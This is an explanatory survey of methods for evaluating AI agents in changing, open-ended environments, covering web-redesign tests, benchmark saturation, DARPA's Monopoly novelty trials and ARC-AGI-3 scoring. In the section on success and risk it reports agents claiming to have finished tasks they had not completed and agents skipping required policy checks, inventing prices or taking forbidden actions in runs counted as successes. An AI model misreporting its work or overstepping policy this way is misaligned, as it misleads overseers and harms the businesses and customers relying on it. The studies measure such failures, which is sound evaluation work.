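# Evaluation methods for AI agents in open-ended, changing environments

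## What a test must show when the environment changes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions and observing the results. Its environment is everything it acts on and observes, such as a game, a computer, a shop or a road. Experts disagree about what counts as an agent. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) list some definitions based on tool use, others based on perceiving, planning and acting, and some that require continual learning. They think the choice of definition matters less than what a given system can do and how it can fail.

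Developers usually test agents on a fixed benchmark, a set of tasks and scoring rules that stays the same for every agent. Suppose a company builds an agent that books flights on one airline's website. In a test on a copy of the site, the agent completes 180 of 200 bookings, or 90%. Then the airline redesigns the site. The date field becomes a pop-up calendar, and an advertisement covers the payment button. The 90% is still correct for the old site, but customers will use the agent on the new one.

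Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, ran something close to this experiment. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, gave each of them six versions modelled on different eras of web design, and kept the tasks and the underlying data the same throughout. One of their agents ran on Qwen-3 4B, a small open language model, which they tested without training on these sites, after training on version 1 alone, and after training on versions 1 to 5. These are its success rates in per cent:

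| Training on these sites | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

On version 1, the untrained agent and the agent trained on version 1 score one point apart, which is no real difference with about a hundred test tasks. On version 5, which has a modern layout, the untrained agent completes nearly twice as many tasks as the trained one. People completed 97.1% of tasks on every version. The model is weak by the standard of late 2026, so the absolute rates mean little for stronger agents. But a developer who tested only on version 1 would have seen nearly equal scores and had no sign that the trained agent's score would fall much further on version 5.

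### New tasks, changing environments and open worlds

People use the phrase "a new situation" for at least three conditions, and each needs its own test. First, the tasks may be new to the agent while the environment works as before, as when a booking agent that knows a site buys its first ticket to Lisbon. Second, the environment may change while the agent works, as when the fare goes up between the search and the payment. Third, the environment may be open-ended, meaning that nobody can list in advance the situations that can arise. An environment can change without being open-ended. If an airline only ever switches between a summer and a winter timetable, a tester can try both. The versions in *TimeWarp* stay fixed within each run, so the experiment measures how an agent copes with an unfamiliar site, but not whether it notices a familiar site changing while it works.

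A closed world is, roughly, one whose variables the tester knows and controls, as in a simulator. An open world contains things that the agent's training did not cover and that the tester did not put there. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (Xu and Ren, 2022) uses a slightly different definition, in which an environment is open when its causal relations change over time. The paper classes the board game Go as artificial and closed, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as real, complex and closed. The ImageNet example shows that a real environment is not necessarily open. A weakness of this definition is that a world whose causal relations change on a known schedule counts as open, even though a tester could write down everything that will happen in it.

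Novelty is a change that breaks an assumption the agent's strategy relies on. For example, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes an underwater robot whose engineers developed its planning software in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the robot's situation. At sea, noise produces many different readings for what is effectively the same situation. The planner treated each reading as a discrepancy between the world and its model and made a new plan, and it could get stuck replanning while the robot froze or drifted off course. The engineers fixed this by grouping the readings into coarse bins, after which the old planning logic worked in open water.

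Noise is nothing unusual at sea. It was a novelty for this planner because the planner relied on a one-to-one match between readings and situations, and a planner that smoothed its readings from the start might never have met the problem. In the same way, a redesign can defeat a booking agent that clicks at a fixed spot on the screen and leave untouched one that looks for the word "Pay". Ishmam and Marino have a measured case. Across the six versions, one vision-language model succeeded on 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks when it read the page's code, and on 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with numbered marks. (A stricter definition ties novelty to the agent's trajectory, the record of steps it took.)

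The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the same tasks after a novelty. From version 1 to version 5, the gap is 13.3 points for the Qwen agent with version-1 training and 3.2 points for the untrained one. The gap measures only the change in success rate, and an agent that fails every task has a gap of zero, so the original success rate should be reported with it.

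### Where fixed benchmarks fall short

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for reading a high benchmark score as a sign of wider ability. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts behind the benchmark rather than a shortcut. Outsiders can rarely check either condition. Tabassi and colleagues point out that models train on text from across the internet, which can accidentally include benchmark tasks.

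Keeping the test secret solves only part of this. Xu and Ren describe what they call the trap of developers' experience. Once developers have run and debugged an agent on a problem, the problem is no longer unknown, and the next agent may contain their solution even if no data leaks. A test of how agents handle the unforeseen therefore becomes less informative with use. Xu and Ren propose generating artificial worlds with randomly chosen causal laws, so that experience of one world helps little in the next. Their paper presents a design but no implementation.

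Scores near the ceiling are another problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest level yet observed and nobody can statistically tell them apart. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth best $s_5$, divide the difference by its standard error, and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

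$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Akhtar and colleagues calculate their saturation index using the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the calculation uses 20 questions. The standard error is then 7.5 points and the index is 0.93, which they label "very high" saturation. Counting all 400 questions would give a standard error of 1.7 points and an index of 0.24, which is "low".

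By one measure, 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks show high or very high saturation. That measure uses the square root of the number of questions. Using the full number hardly changes how the benchmarks rank, but only 18.3% of them keep the same label, so the count of 29 is a rough figure. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, although only four were private. Saturation can be a good sign, since the models may have mastered the task. In a changing environment, however, it hides differences that matter. Two agents that both score 97% look the same, but after a redesign one might drop to 90% and the other to 40%.

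Harder questions would help with the ceiling, but a fixed benchmark would still hold its conditions constant. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that static tests can hide failures that appear only in deployment or over longer periods. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains, the standard inference from a score is to unseen cases sampled at random, and even that needs supporting assumptions. A redesigned website is not another random draw from the old one, so ten thousand bookings on the old site would give a very precise estimate for that site but not for the new one.

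The same constancy makes fixed benchmarks good for comparing agents. If one agent books on Monday and another on Tuesday, after fares have changed, we can't tell whether the agent or the day caused the difference in results. Tests on the live web have this weakness, and simulated sites avoid it. A middle course is to change one thing deliberately and keep the rest fixed. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single switch that replaces one control on a page with a different version, while the instructions and success conditions stay the same. Its 152 tasks consist of 65 basic scenarios and 87 such variants. This method isolates the effect of a change, but it covers only changes that somebody thought of beforehand, so the test is not open-ended. Fixed benchmarks can also understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it.

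### Success and risk

Task success is the share of tasks an agent completes, or a score, such as profit, that rises with achievement. The result can depend on who decides that a task is complete. When Emelyanov and colleagues compared agents' claims of completion with the website's event log, they found that one agent had declared every task finished but had met the conditions for 59% of them.

A test can also measure anticipatory risk management, which means identifying in advance what could go wrong and acting to prevent it or limit the damage. Risk is the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. Two agents can be equally successful at a task but take quite different risks.

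*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline help desk. The airline's policy lets customers cancel for a refund within 24 hours of booking. A customer writes that she booked this morning and wants to cancel. One agent checks the date on the reservation before cancelling, while another takes her word for it. She was telling the truth, so the airline's database ends up the same either way, and the benchmark gives both agents full marks.

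Suppose, using invented numbers, that both agents score 100% in a test with 100 honest customers. After launch, 5 customers in 100 give a false date, and each wrong refund costs the airline $400. The airline loses nothing on these customers with the agent that checks dates, but with the other it loses $2,000 per hundred cancellations, or an average of $20 each. Neither agent has changed since the test, which missed this difference because it included no dishonest customers.

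Rabinovich and colleagues looked for this pattern with software that turns each written policy into a small program, identifies the facts the program needs, and searches the agent's record for any earlier step that fetched them. They ran six models four times on each of 50 tasks. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the successful runs that changed a booking had skipped a required check.

Broader checks find procedural breaches in a larger share of successful runs. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on airline and retail help-desk tasks and found breaches in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. The breaches included made-up prices, misquoted rules and forbidden actions. Excluding these runs changed the ranking of the models. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61, but it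 lost by 0.16 to 0.27 when only clean successes counted. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, was also the judge. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% of them, which suggests that false alarms were rare but does not show how many breaches the judge missed.

Both studies show that an agent can succeed at its task and still act in risky ways, but neither quite measures foresight. An agent that checks a date because the policy requires it is following a rule that someone else wrote after thinking about what could go wrong. In an open-ended environment, some dangers won't be covered by any rule. Cao and colleagues also treat every breach as equally disqualifying, so an unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden refund. A measure of risk would have to weight breaches by severity.

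### Predictive and incremental validity

It seems plausible that an agent that checks before it acts will do better when its assumptions fail. Two concepts from psychological testing can help measure whether it does. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a separate outcome measured later. Incremental validity is how much a second measure improves a forecast already made from the first. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) takes the idea of incremental validity from a 1963 paper by Sechrest.

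Let $Y$ be the outcome, say the share of bookings each agent gets right in the months after the redesign. Let $S$ be its earlier task success and $R$ its earlier score for managing risk. An analyst fits two forecasts,

$$Y = a + bS \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = a' + b'S + cR,$$

and compares their errors on agents that played no part in the fitting. If the forecast with $R$ has the smaller error, $R$ has incremental validity over $S$. It is quite possible for $R$ to predict $Y$ well on its own and still add nothing, because the careful agents may just be the more capable ones.

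In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether 23 language models' scores on popular tests of common sense correlated with their performance on eight other tasks that need it. Some raw correlations were high, such as 0.88 between a benchmark of ambiguous references and a task about characters' false beliefs. Once they controlled for model size, model family (there were six) and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no correlation remained statistically significant. Yet when they forecast the results of a model family left out of the fitting, adding the common-sense scores clearly improved the forecasts on two of the eight tasks. They attribute part of the ambiguity to the small number of models. They also collected scores and outcomes together, so strictly this is evidence about association, not forecasting.

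Finding enough agents to compare may be the hardest part. With 10 agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level; with 23 the threshold is about 0.41, and with 96 about 0.20. Zhu began with 548 model configurations from a public leaderboard, but only 96 had scores on all twelve of the benchmarks he needed. Even 96 overstates the number of independent cases, because several configurations can be the same model at different effort settings. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two measures will rise together. A risk score should therefore at least predict later performance better than release date does.

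Measuring harmful outcomes requires more runs as well as more agents. If an agent does no harm in 300 independent runs, its true rate of harmful runs could still be nearly 1% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to the conditions tested.

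## Monopoly with changed rules: the DARPA novelty trials

From 2019 to 2023 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, ran SAIL-ON, a programme on AI agents whose environment changes without warning. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". The programme aimed to classify and measure novelty, to build agents that act sensibly when they meet it, and to test those agents in several domains, including a military one.

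In earlier research, the people who built an agent usually also invented the novelties used to test it, so they knew what changes to prepare it for. DARPA therefore gave the two jobs to different teams. Ten teams built agents and six built tests, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by DARPA's manager for the programme. The testers released a few example novelties but kept the ones for the evaluations secret. Their test environments included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and image recognition.

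The teams also sorted novelties into eight types, so that a test could cover different kinds of change. These are the types in the final version, with the chess examples that Holder and colleagues give:

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no goals | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other players | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How other players behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
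| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | What happens when things affect each other | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing piece |
| Environment | Conditions that don't depend on any one piece or player | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What other players are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
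| Events | Series of changes that no player directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that the order is not a scale of difficulty. An agent may not need to respond to a slower opponent, while a few extra columns could break a chess program that handles only the standard board.

### A trial of a hundred games

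In Monopoly, up to four players move around a board, buy properties and charge each other rent, and the last solvent player wins. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses on them, which raises the rent steeply.

Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe the simulator for these tests in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* and explain why similar-looking changes can have very different effects. Boardwalk and Park Place are both blue. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, it becomes its own colour group, and its owner can build on it straight away. An agent that understands colour groups should now assign it a higher value. If both turn lime green, the agent can keep playing exactly as before.

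Extra dice have the less obvious effect of making the railroads a relatively better investment. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next turn, by rolling a double one. With three dice the lowest roll is three, so this can't happen. A visitor is then less likely to pay rent twice in a row to the owner of a colour group, which makes colour groups less valuable compared with the railroads, which lie far apart.

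A trial is a series of 100 games in which the agent plays against three baseline programs that follow fixed strategies. The first games use the ordinary rules. At a point the agent doesn't know in advance, the testers introduce one novelty and keep it until the end of the trial. The agent can learn from game to game, but it can't stop to retrain, and it starts each trial afresh.

The testers score whether an agent notices a change separately from how well it copes with it. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports a change after the novelty arrives and has raised no false alarm before it. The testers also count how many games the agent needs to notice the change, averaged over the correctly detected trials. Pinto, Renz and colleagues proposed these measures in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* and tried them on Angry Birds. One agent detected one novelty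 in every trial, after 4.3 levels on average, but detected another in only 54% of trials, after an average of 52.9 levels. Because the average leaves out the misses, an agent that notices only obvious changes can look fast.

The detection score also depends on when the novelty arrives. If it arrives in game 11, an agent that raises a single alarm in a randomly chosen game will get credit in 90% of trials without looking at the board. In *OpenMIND*, a presentation of their own agent, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report a real case of this kind. When they removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent, it raised fewer false alarms, but its detection score also fell. Evaluations should therefore report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

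To measure coping, the testers compare the agent's win rate after the change, $A_{\text{after}}$, with the win rate of a baseline program. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) uses the baseline's win rate before the change, and performance task improvement (PTI) uses its win rate after the change:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{A_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{after}} + B_{\text{after}}}$$

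Suppose the baseline wins 65% of ordinary games and 26% of games after the change, while the agent wins 52% after the change. The agent's NRP is 0.8, which looks like a failure, but its PTI is 0.67 because it wins twice as often as the baseline under the same new rules. To measure long-run performance, the testers calculate PTI on the last tenth of the games after the change, when the agent has had the most time to learn.

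### Noticing a change and coping with it

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, published the results of one Monopoly evaluation, which a separate team ran without telling them what the novelties were. It used an older division into three types. Class novelties add new kinds of objects or actions, attribute novelties change properties such as rents, and representation novelties rearrange things such as the order of the squares. The figures are percentages of trials detected and of games won:

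| Novelty | Agent: detected | Best competitor: detected | Agent: won | Best competitor: won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
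| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

Four equally good players would each win 25% of games, so both agents were far better than the baseline programs at ordinary Monopoly. With hard class novelties, the stronger agent's win rate fell to 28.9%, only slightly above an equal share, although it detected 48% of them. With hard representation novelties, it detected 32% and won 81.6% of games, more than under the ordinary rules. Across the nine conditions, the correlation between its detection and win rates is 0.17, far too low to be statistically significant with so few data points.

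The detection rates probably come from about 30 trials per condition, since they include values such as 90.32% (28 of 31) and 3.33% (1 of 30). With so few trials, the rates are imprecise, and the difference between 48% and 32% could be chance. The 53-point difference in wins comes from far more games and is much harder to explain by chance.

An agent can cope with a change it hasn't noticed if its method doesn't depend on the thing that changed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed their agent to look only one move ahead and to score each possible position from current property values, expected rents and the prospect of completing a colour group. It makes no long-term plans that a reshuffled board could disrupt, so some of the representation novelties may not have been novelties for this agent.

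An agent can also detect a change without being able to adapt to it. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later agent, from a team that included most of the same researchers, that predicts the result of each action and compares it with what happens. For example, if the agent predicts that a player with $500 will have $450 left after paying a $50 jail fine, but the player has $477 left, it calculates that the fine is now $23. Detecting this change gives the agent nearly everything it needs to adapt. But if a new rule lets players lend each other money, an agent may detect the first loan immediately and still be unable to judge when borrowing is wise.

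The 2021 table doesn't show whether noticing the novelty helped the agent, because it doesn't separate trials in which the agent noticed from those in which it didn't. Thai and colleagues came closer by comparing their agent with a copy that lacked the component for detecting changes and updating the agent's model of the game. The full agent won 83.2% of games with action novelties, compared with 76.4% for the copy. It won 81.9% compared with 68.5% for relation novelties, and 89.6% compared with 72.5% for interaction novelties. Noticing and adapting together therefore added 7 to 17 percentage points, but even without them the agent won more than two thirds of its games because it was already good at Monopoly. The developers ran this comparison themselves. Since it removes detection and adaptation together, the effect of noticing alone remains unknown.

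The outside evaluation tested the same agent on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 trials, and the agent detected all of them except a fifth of the hard relation novelties. Thai and colleagues attribute the misses to changes that stay hidden until the agent takes a particular action. For example, a new rule for building on the green properties applies only once a player owns all of them, which the agent might never do in a whole trial. Missing such a change may be harmless, because the agent can't build on those properties anyway until it owns them all. Similarly, a booking agent that never books return flights won't notice that the return form has changed until a customer asks for a return flight.

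### Changes that make the task easier

Pinto and colleagues call a novelty a bonus if the best agents can score higher after it than a baseline agent scored before, a hazard if they can only score lower, and neutral if the level stays about the same. The Monopoly table suggests that some novelties were bonuses. With medium attribute novelties and hard representation novelties, both the agent and its best competitor won more than they had under the ordinary rules. A player can also benefit from a change that doesn't help it directly, because wins are relative and the three baseline programs never adapt. If a new rule makes their fixed strategies less effective, the fourth player wins more games.

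This is why a comparison with earlier performance can mislead. Pinto and colleagues scored both comparisons on a scale where 0.5 means equal to the baseline. On one hazard in Angry Birds, an agent scored 0.12 against the baseline's performance before the change but 0.74 against the baseline on the same altered levels. It coped much better than the baseline, though the first score alone suggests that it failed. On one bonus, another agent scored 0.52 and 0.49. It did about as well as baseline agents that made no attempt to adapt, though the first score alone suggests that it adapted. The adaptation gap has the same weakness, since it also compares an agent's success before and after the change. For the Monopoly agent, the gap is 47.6 points with hard class novelties and minus 5.1 points with hard representation novelties, and neither figure separates the agent's skill from the effect of the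 change on the game.

A shortcut can be harder to notice than an obstacle. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a DARPA-funded test in which an agent crosses a small grid containing doors, keys and lava. It distinguishes changes that lengthen the best route (barriers), shorten it (shortcuts) or leave its length the same (deltas). If a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that has stopped exploring may go on fetching the key forever. Its score stays the same, so neither the agent nor a tester who looks only for a drop in score would notice the missed shortcut. Sometimes, though, an agent should ignore a new opportunity. In the Minecraft tests, Musliner and colleagues found that an axe made cutting wood easier, but making one took more effort than it could spare the agent in a single game, so an agent should use an axe it already has but not make one.

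*NovGrid* has four measures of its own. Resilience is the agent's score just after the change, before any further learning, minus the score of a random agent. The other three are the score after one further attempt, the final score, and the number of steps needed to reach it. Balloch and colleagues trained an agent for 500,000 steps to open a door with one key, and then made a different key the right one. Resilience was only 0.05, and the score after one more attempt was 0.22. After about 300,000 more steps, the agent reached about 0.8, which was still below its score before the change. It could adapt only through further training, which would take too long for a player with fewer than 100 games left or a booking agent with a customer waiting.

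### Half credit for turning back

The Monopoly trials record only wins, although the strategy of the strongest agent in the 2021 evaluation included anticipatory risk management. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues made the agent reject any purchase that could leave it unable to pay the highest rent it might face in the next round, even if the purchase looked profitable on average. They don't report how the agent performs without this safeguard, so its contribution to the win rate is unknown. The safeguard also relies on the agent's estimate of the most it might have to pay, which could be too low if a rule change added a new kind of charge.

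The programme's military test came closer to scoring risk. In a simulated mission that Chadwick and colleagues call Scenario Zero, an AI-controlled fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The novelty is a longer missile range. In the failure they describe, the agent doesn't recognise that anything has changed, and keeps sending aircraft that the missiles destroy. They score the possible outcomes as follows:

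| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Target destroyed, no friendly losses, within the time limit | 1 |
| Target not destroyed, no friendly losses, within the time limit | 0.5 |
| Target not destroyed and aircraft lost, or time limit exceeded | 0 |

Chadwick and colleagues take a score of 0.5 to mean that the agent detected the novelty and understood it well enough to justify aborting. But the conditions for that score concern only the outcome. An agent that never takes off meets them, and so does one that gets lost and flies home. Suppose a tester runs 50 missions with the ordinary missile range and 50 with a longer one. One agent always aborts, while another succeeds on the ordinary missions and turns back on the rest. Both score 0.5 on the missions with the longer range. Only the ordinary missions, where the second agent scores 1, show that it can tell the two ranges apart.

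The half point for turning back also determines how much risk the agent will accept. Suppose the agent believes it will succeed with probability $p$ and otherwise lose the aircraft. Attacking then has an expected score of $p$, so an agent that maximises its score will attack whenever $p$ is above 0.5, accepting up to a 50% chance of being shot down. If turning back scored 0.9, it would accept at most 10%. The right score depends on how bad it is to lose the aircraft compared with leaving the target standing. A commander has to decide that, and the answer may change from one mission to the next. The scale also has no score for destroying the target and then losing the jet.

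Even so, half credit is better than a score that treats a safe retreat and a lost aircraft as the same failure. It rewards limiting the damage whether or not the agent foresaw the danger, so a pilot who notices the longer range in advance gets the same half point as one who turns back after a missile misses.

### What the trials predict about other novelties

In the 2021 table, the stronger agent won an average of 74.6% of games across the eight conditions other than hard class novelties, and at least 61.5% in each. A forecast of about 75% for hard class novelties, based on that average, would have been 46 points too high.

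The ordinary win rate better predicted which agent would win more often. The agent that was stronger at normal Monopoly also won more than its best competitor in eight of the nine conditions. The exception was again hard class novelties, where the competitor won 43.2% of games to the agent's 28.9%, despite detecting half as many novelties. Choosing by either ordinary win rate or detection rate would therefore have favored the wrong agent for these novelties, which lowered the favored agent's win rate the most.

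The testers' labels of easy, medium and hard were also poor predictors of the agent's win rate. As the labeled difficulty increased, the win rate fell for class novelties and rose for representation novelties. For attribute novelties, it was highest at medium difficulty. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so heavily on the agent. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) hope that measures of a domain's complexity, such as its number of dimensions and the diversity of its contents, will one day make it possible to predict difficulty.

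*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), from the Angry Birds testers, combined eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to make 40 kinds of task. A tester can then see whether an agent's success with a novelty carries over from one situation to another, and whether the agent handles several novelties in the same situation. The agent can't solve a task without dealing with the novelty, whereas in Monopoly it could miss one without harm. People did far better than the 11 agents tested, and some agents that were good at the normal tasks did much worse after a change.

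Nobody appears to have compared the Monopoly scores with how the same agents later performed in a real deployment, so whether the scores predict that performance is unknown. Kejriwal and Thomas mention three teams with agents in the Monopoly evaluations, which is too few for a meaningful correlation with any other measure. These agents were not built on language models. A later section describes similar tests for agents that are.

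Two lessons from Holder and colleagues' review fit the Monopoly results. How well an agent reacts does not directly depend on accurate detection, and identifying the kind of novelty did not significantly help agents adapt. The second lesson doesn't contradict Thai and colleagues, whose comparison removed the whole component at once. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues want systems that go beyond recovering from adverse events and get better at handling them through experience, as an immune system does. A trial that resets the agent after each novelty can't test for this ability.

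Holder and colleagues consider secrecy essential but also acknowledge that it makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. The secrecy was incomplete because the testers periodically released some past novelties to help the teams prepare for the next round. In 2021 the agent detected between 32% and 90% of novelties, depending on the condition, and by 2023 its successor detected nearly all the novelties it faced. The two evaluations used different types of novelty, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The later agent may well be better at noticing the unexpected, but its developers also had two more years to learn what these testers tended to change.

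## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games. Unlike the Monopoly agents, which knew the rules until the testers changed one, an agent in ARC-AGI-3 starts without knowing any of the rules or even what it has to do to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, launched the test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists the four abilities it wants to measure: exploring, modeling how a game works, working out what to aim for, and planning how to get there.

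### Finding the rules and the goal

At each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, while a language model gets it as text. The agent then takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action, or select a cell by its coordinates. Nothing moves until the agent acts. The agent knows which actions are available and which level it is on, but not what the actions do, what the shapes stand for or how to complete a level. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise contains only instructions for replying.

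The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also keep the games' names secret, using four-character codes instead, because a name could give away the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To check that two games differ, the designers look for a single program that solves both. They consider the games too similar if that program is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

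The public game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players aren't told which shape they control, so they have to start by acting and comparing the new grid with the old one. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra played the game in a setup that let it write and run programs. Astra first worked out how to move through the maze and wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote a second program with rules for fighting the guards. A third modelled the patrols, because they may block a free path a few moves later. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened so that Astra could correct its model. People had no such tools, but 9 of the 13 who tried tu93 completed all nine levels.

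### Comparing an agent with people

ARC Prize counts the agent's actions on each level and compares them with those of people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If people need $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the agent needs $a_l$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

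$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+\dots+k}{1+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\,S_1 + 2\,S_2 + \dots + n\,S_n}{1+\dots+n}\right)$$

Later levels count more because an agent may complete the first by luck. The first term prevents an agent from making up for missing levels by being fast on the others. The total score is the average over all games. These are the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The formula in the technical report instead applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32.

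Here is an invented example with six levels:

| Level | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × level number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 1.15 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 10.38, and the level numbers add up to 21, so the agent scores 49.4%. It completed five of the six levels (83%). If it had matched people exactly on those five, it would have scored 71.4%.

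ARC Prize got the human figures by paying members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports 458 participants, while the technical report gives 486. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Usually 10 to 15 people tried each public game, once each. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an even number of players completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. It originally used the second-best player's count, but this made the score too dependent on luck.

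ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two people solved each one. It dropped or revised games that didn't pass this test. But players finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. The baseline can also depend on very few people. Only 2 of 14 players finished the public game bp35, so the baseline for its ninth and last level, which carries a fifth of the game's weight, would be set by the slower of those two.

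The other 110 games are private. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test models that run on their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the remaining 55 "fully private" games for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

### What counting actions adds

An agent can complete a level without understanding it by trying actions until something works. StochasticGoose, the agent that won a trial competition in 2025, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and searched among those. It completed 18 levels and would have received full credit for them under a plain success rate. Its developer, Dries Smit of the research company Tufa Labs, explained in an interview with Tim Scarfe why this approach did far worse once ARC Prize began scoring efficiency. The number of actions measures how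 much experience an agent needed, which is closer to what people usually mean by learning quickly.

However, the action count is an imperfect measure of learning because it also includes the actions needed to carry out the solution. An agent that understands the rules immediately but takes an inefficient route can get the same score as one that learns slowly and then plays perfectly. ARC Prize estimates how many actions an expert would need for a level. Subtracting that estimate from the agent's total would give a rough count of the actions it spent on exploration and mistakes.

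The efficiency score is also less informative about the newest models than it was about StochasticGoose, because for them it mostly duplicates the completion rate. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with its memory preserved between moves, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could complete the games.

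The scoring rules don't penalize thinking. Astra's best run on the semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Players earned extra for solving a game but not for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to stop and think when they could try another key.

### Does the score penalise recklessness?

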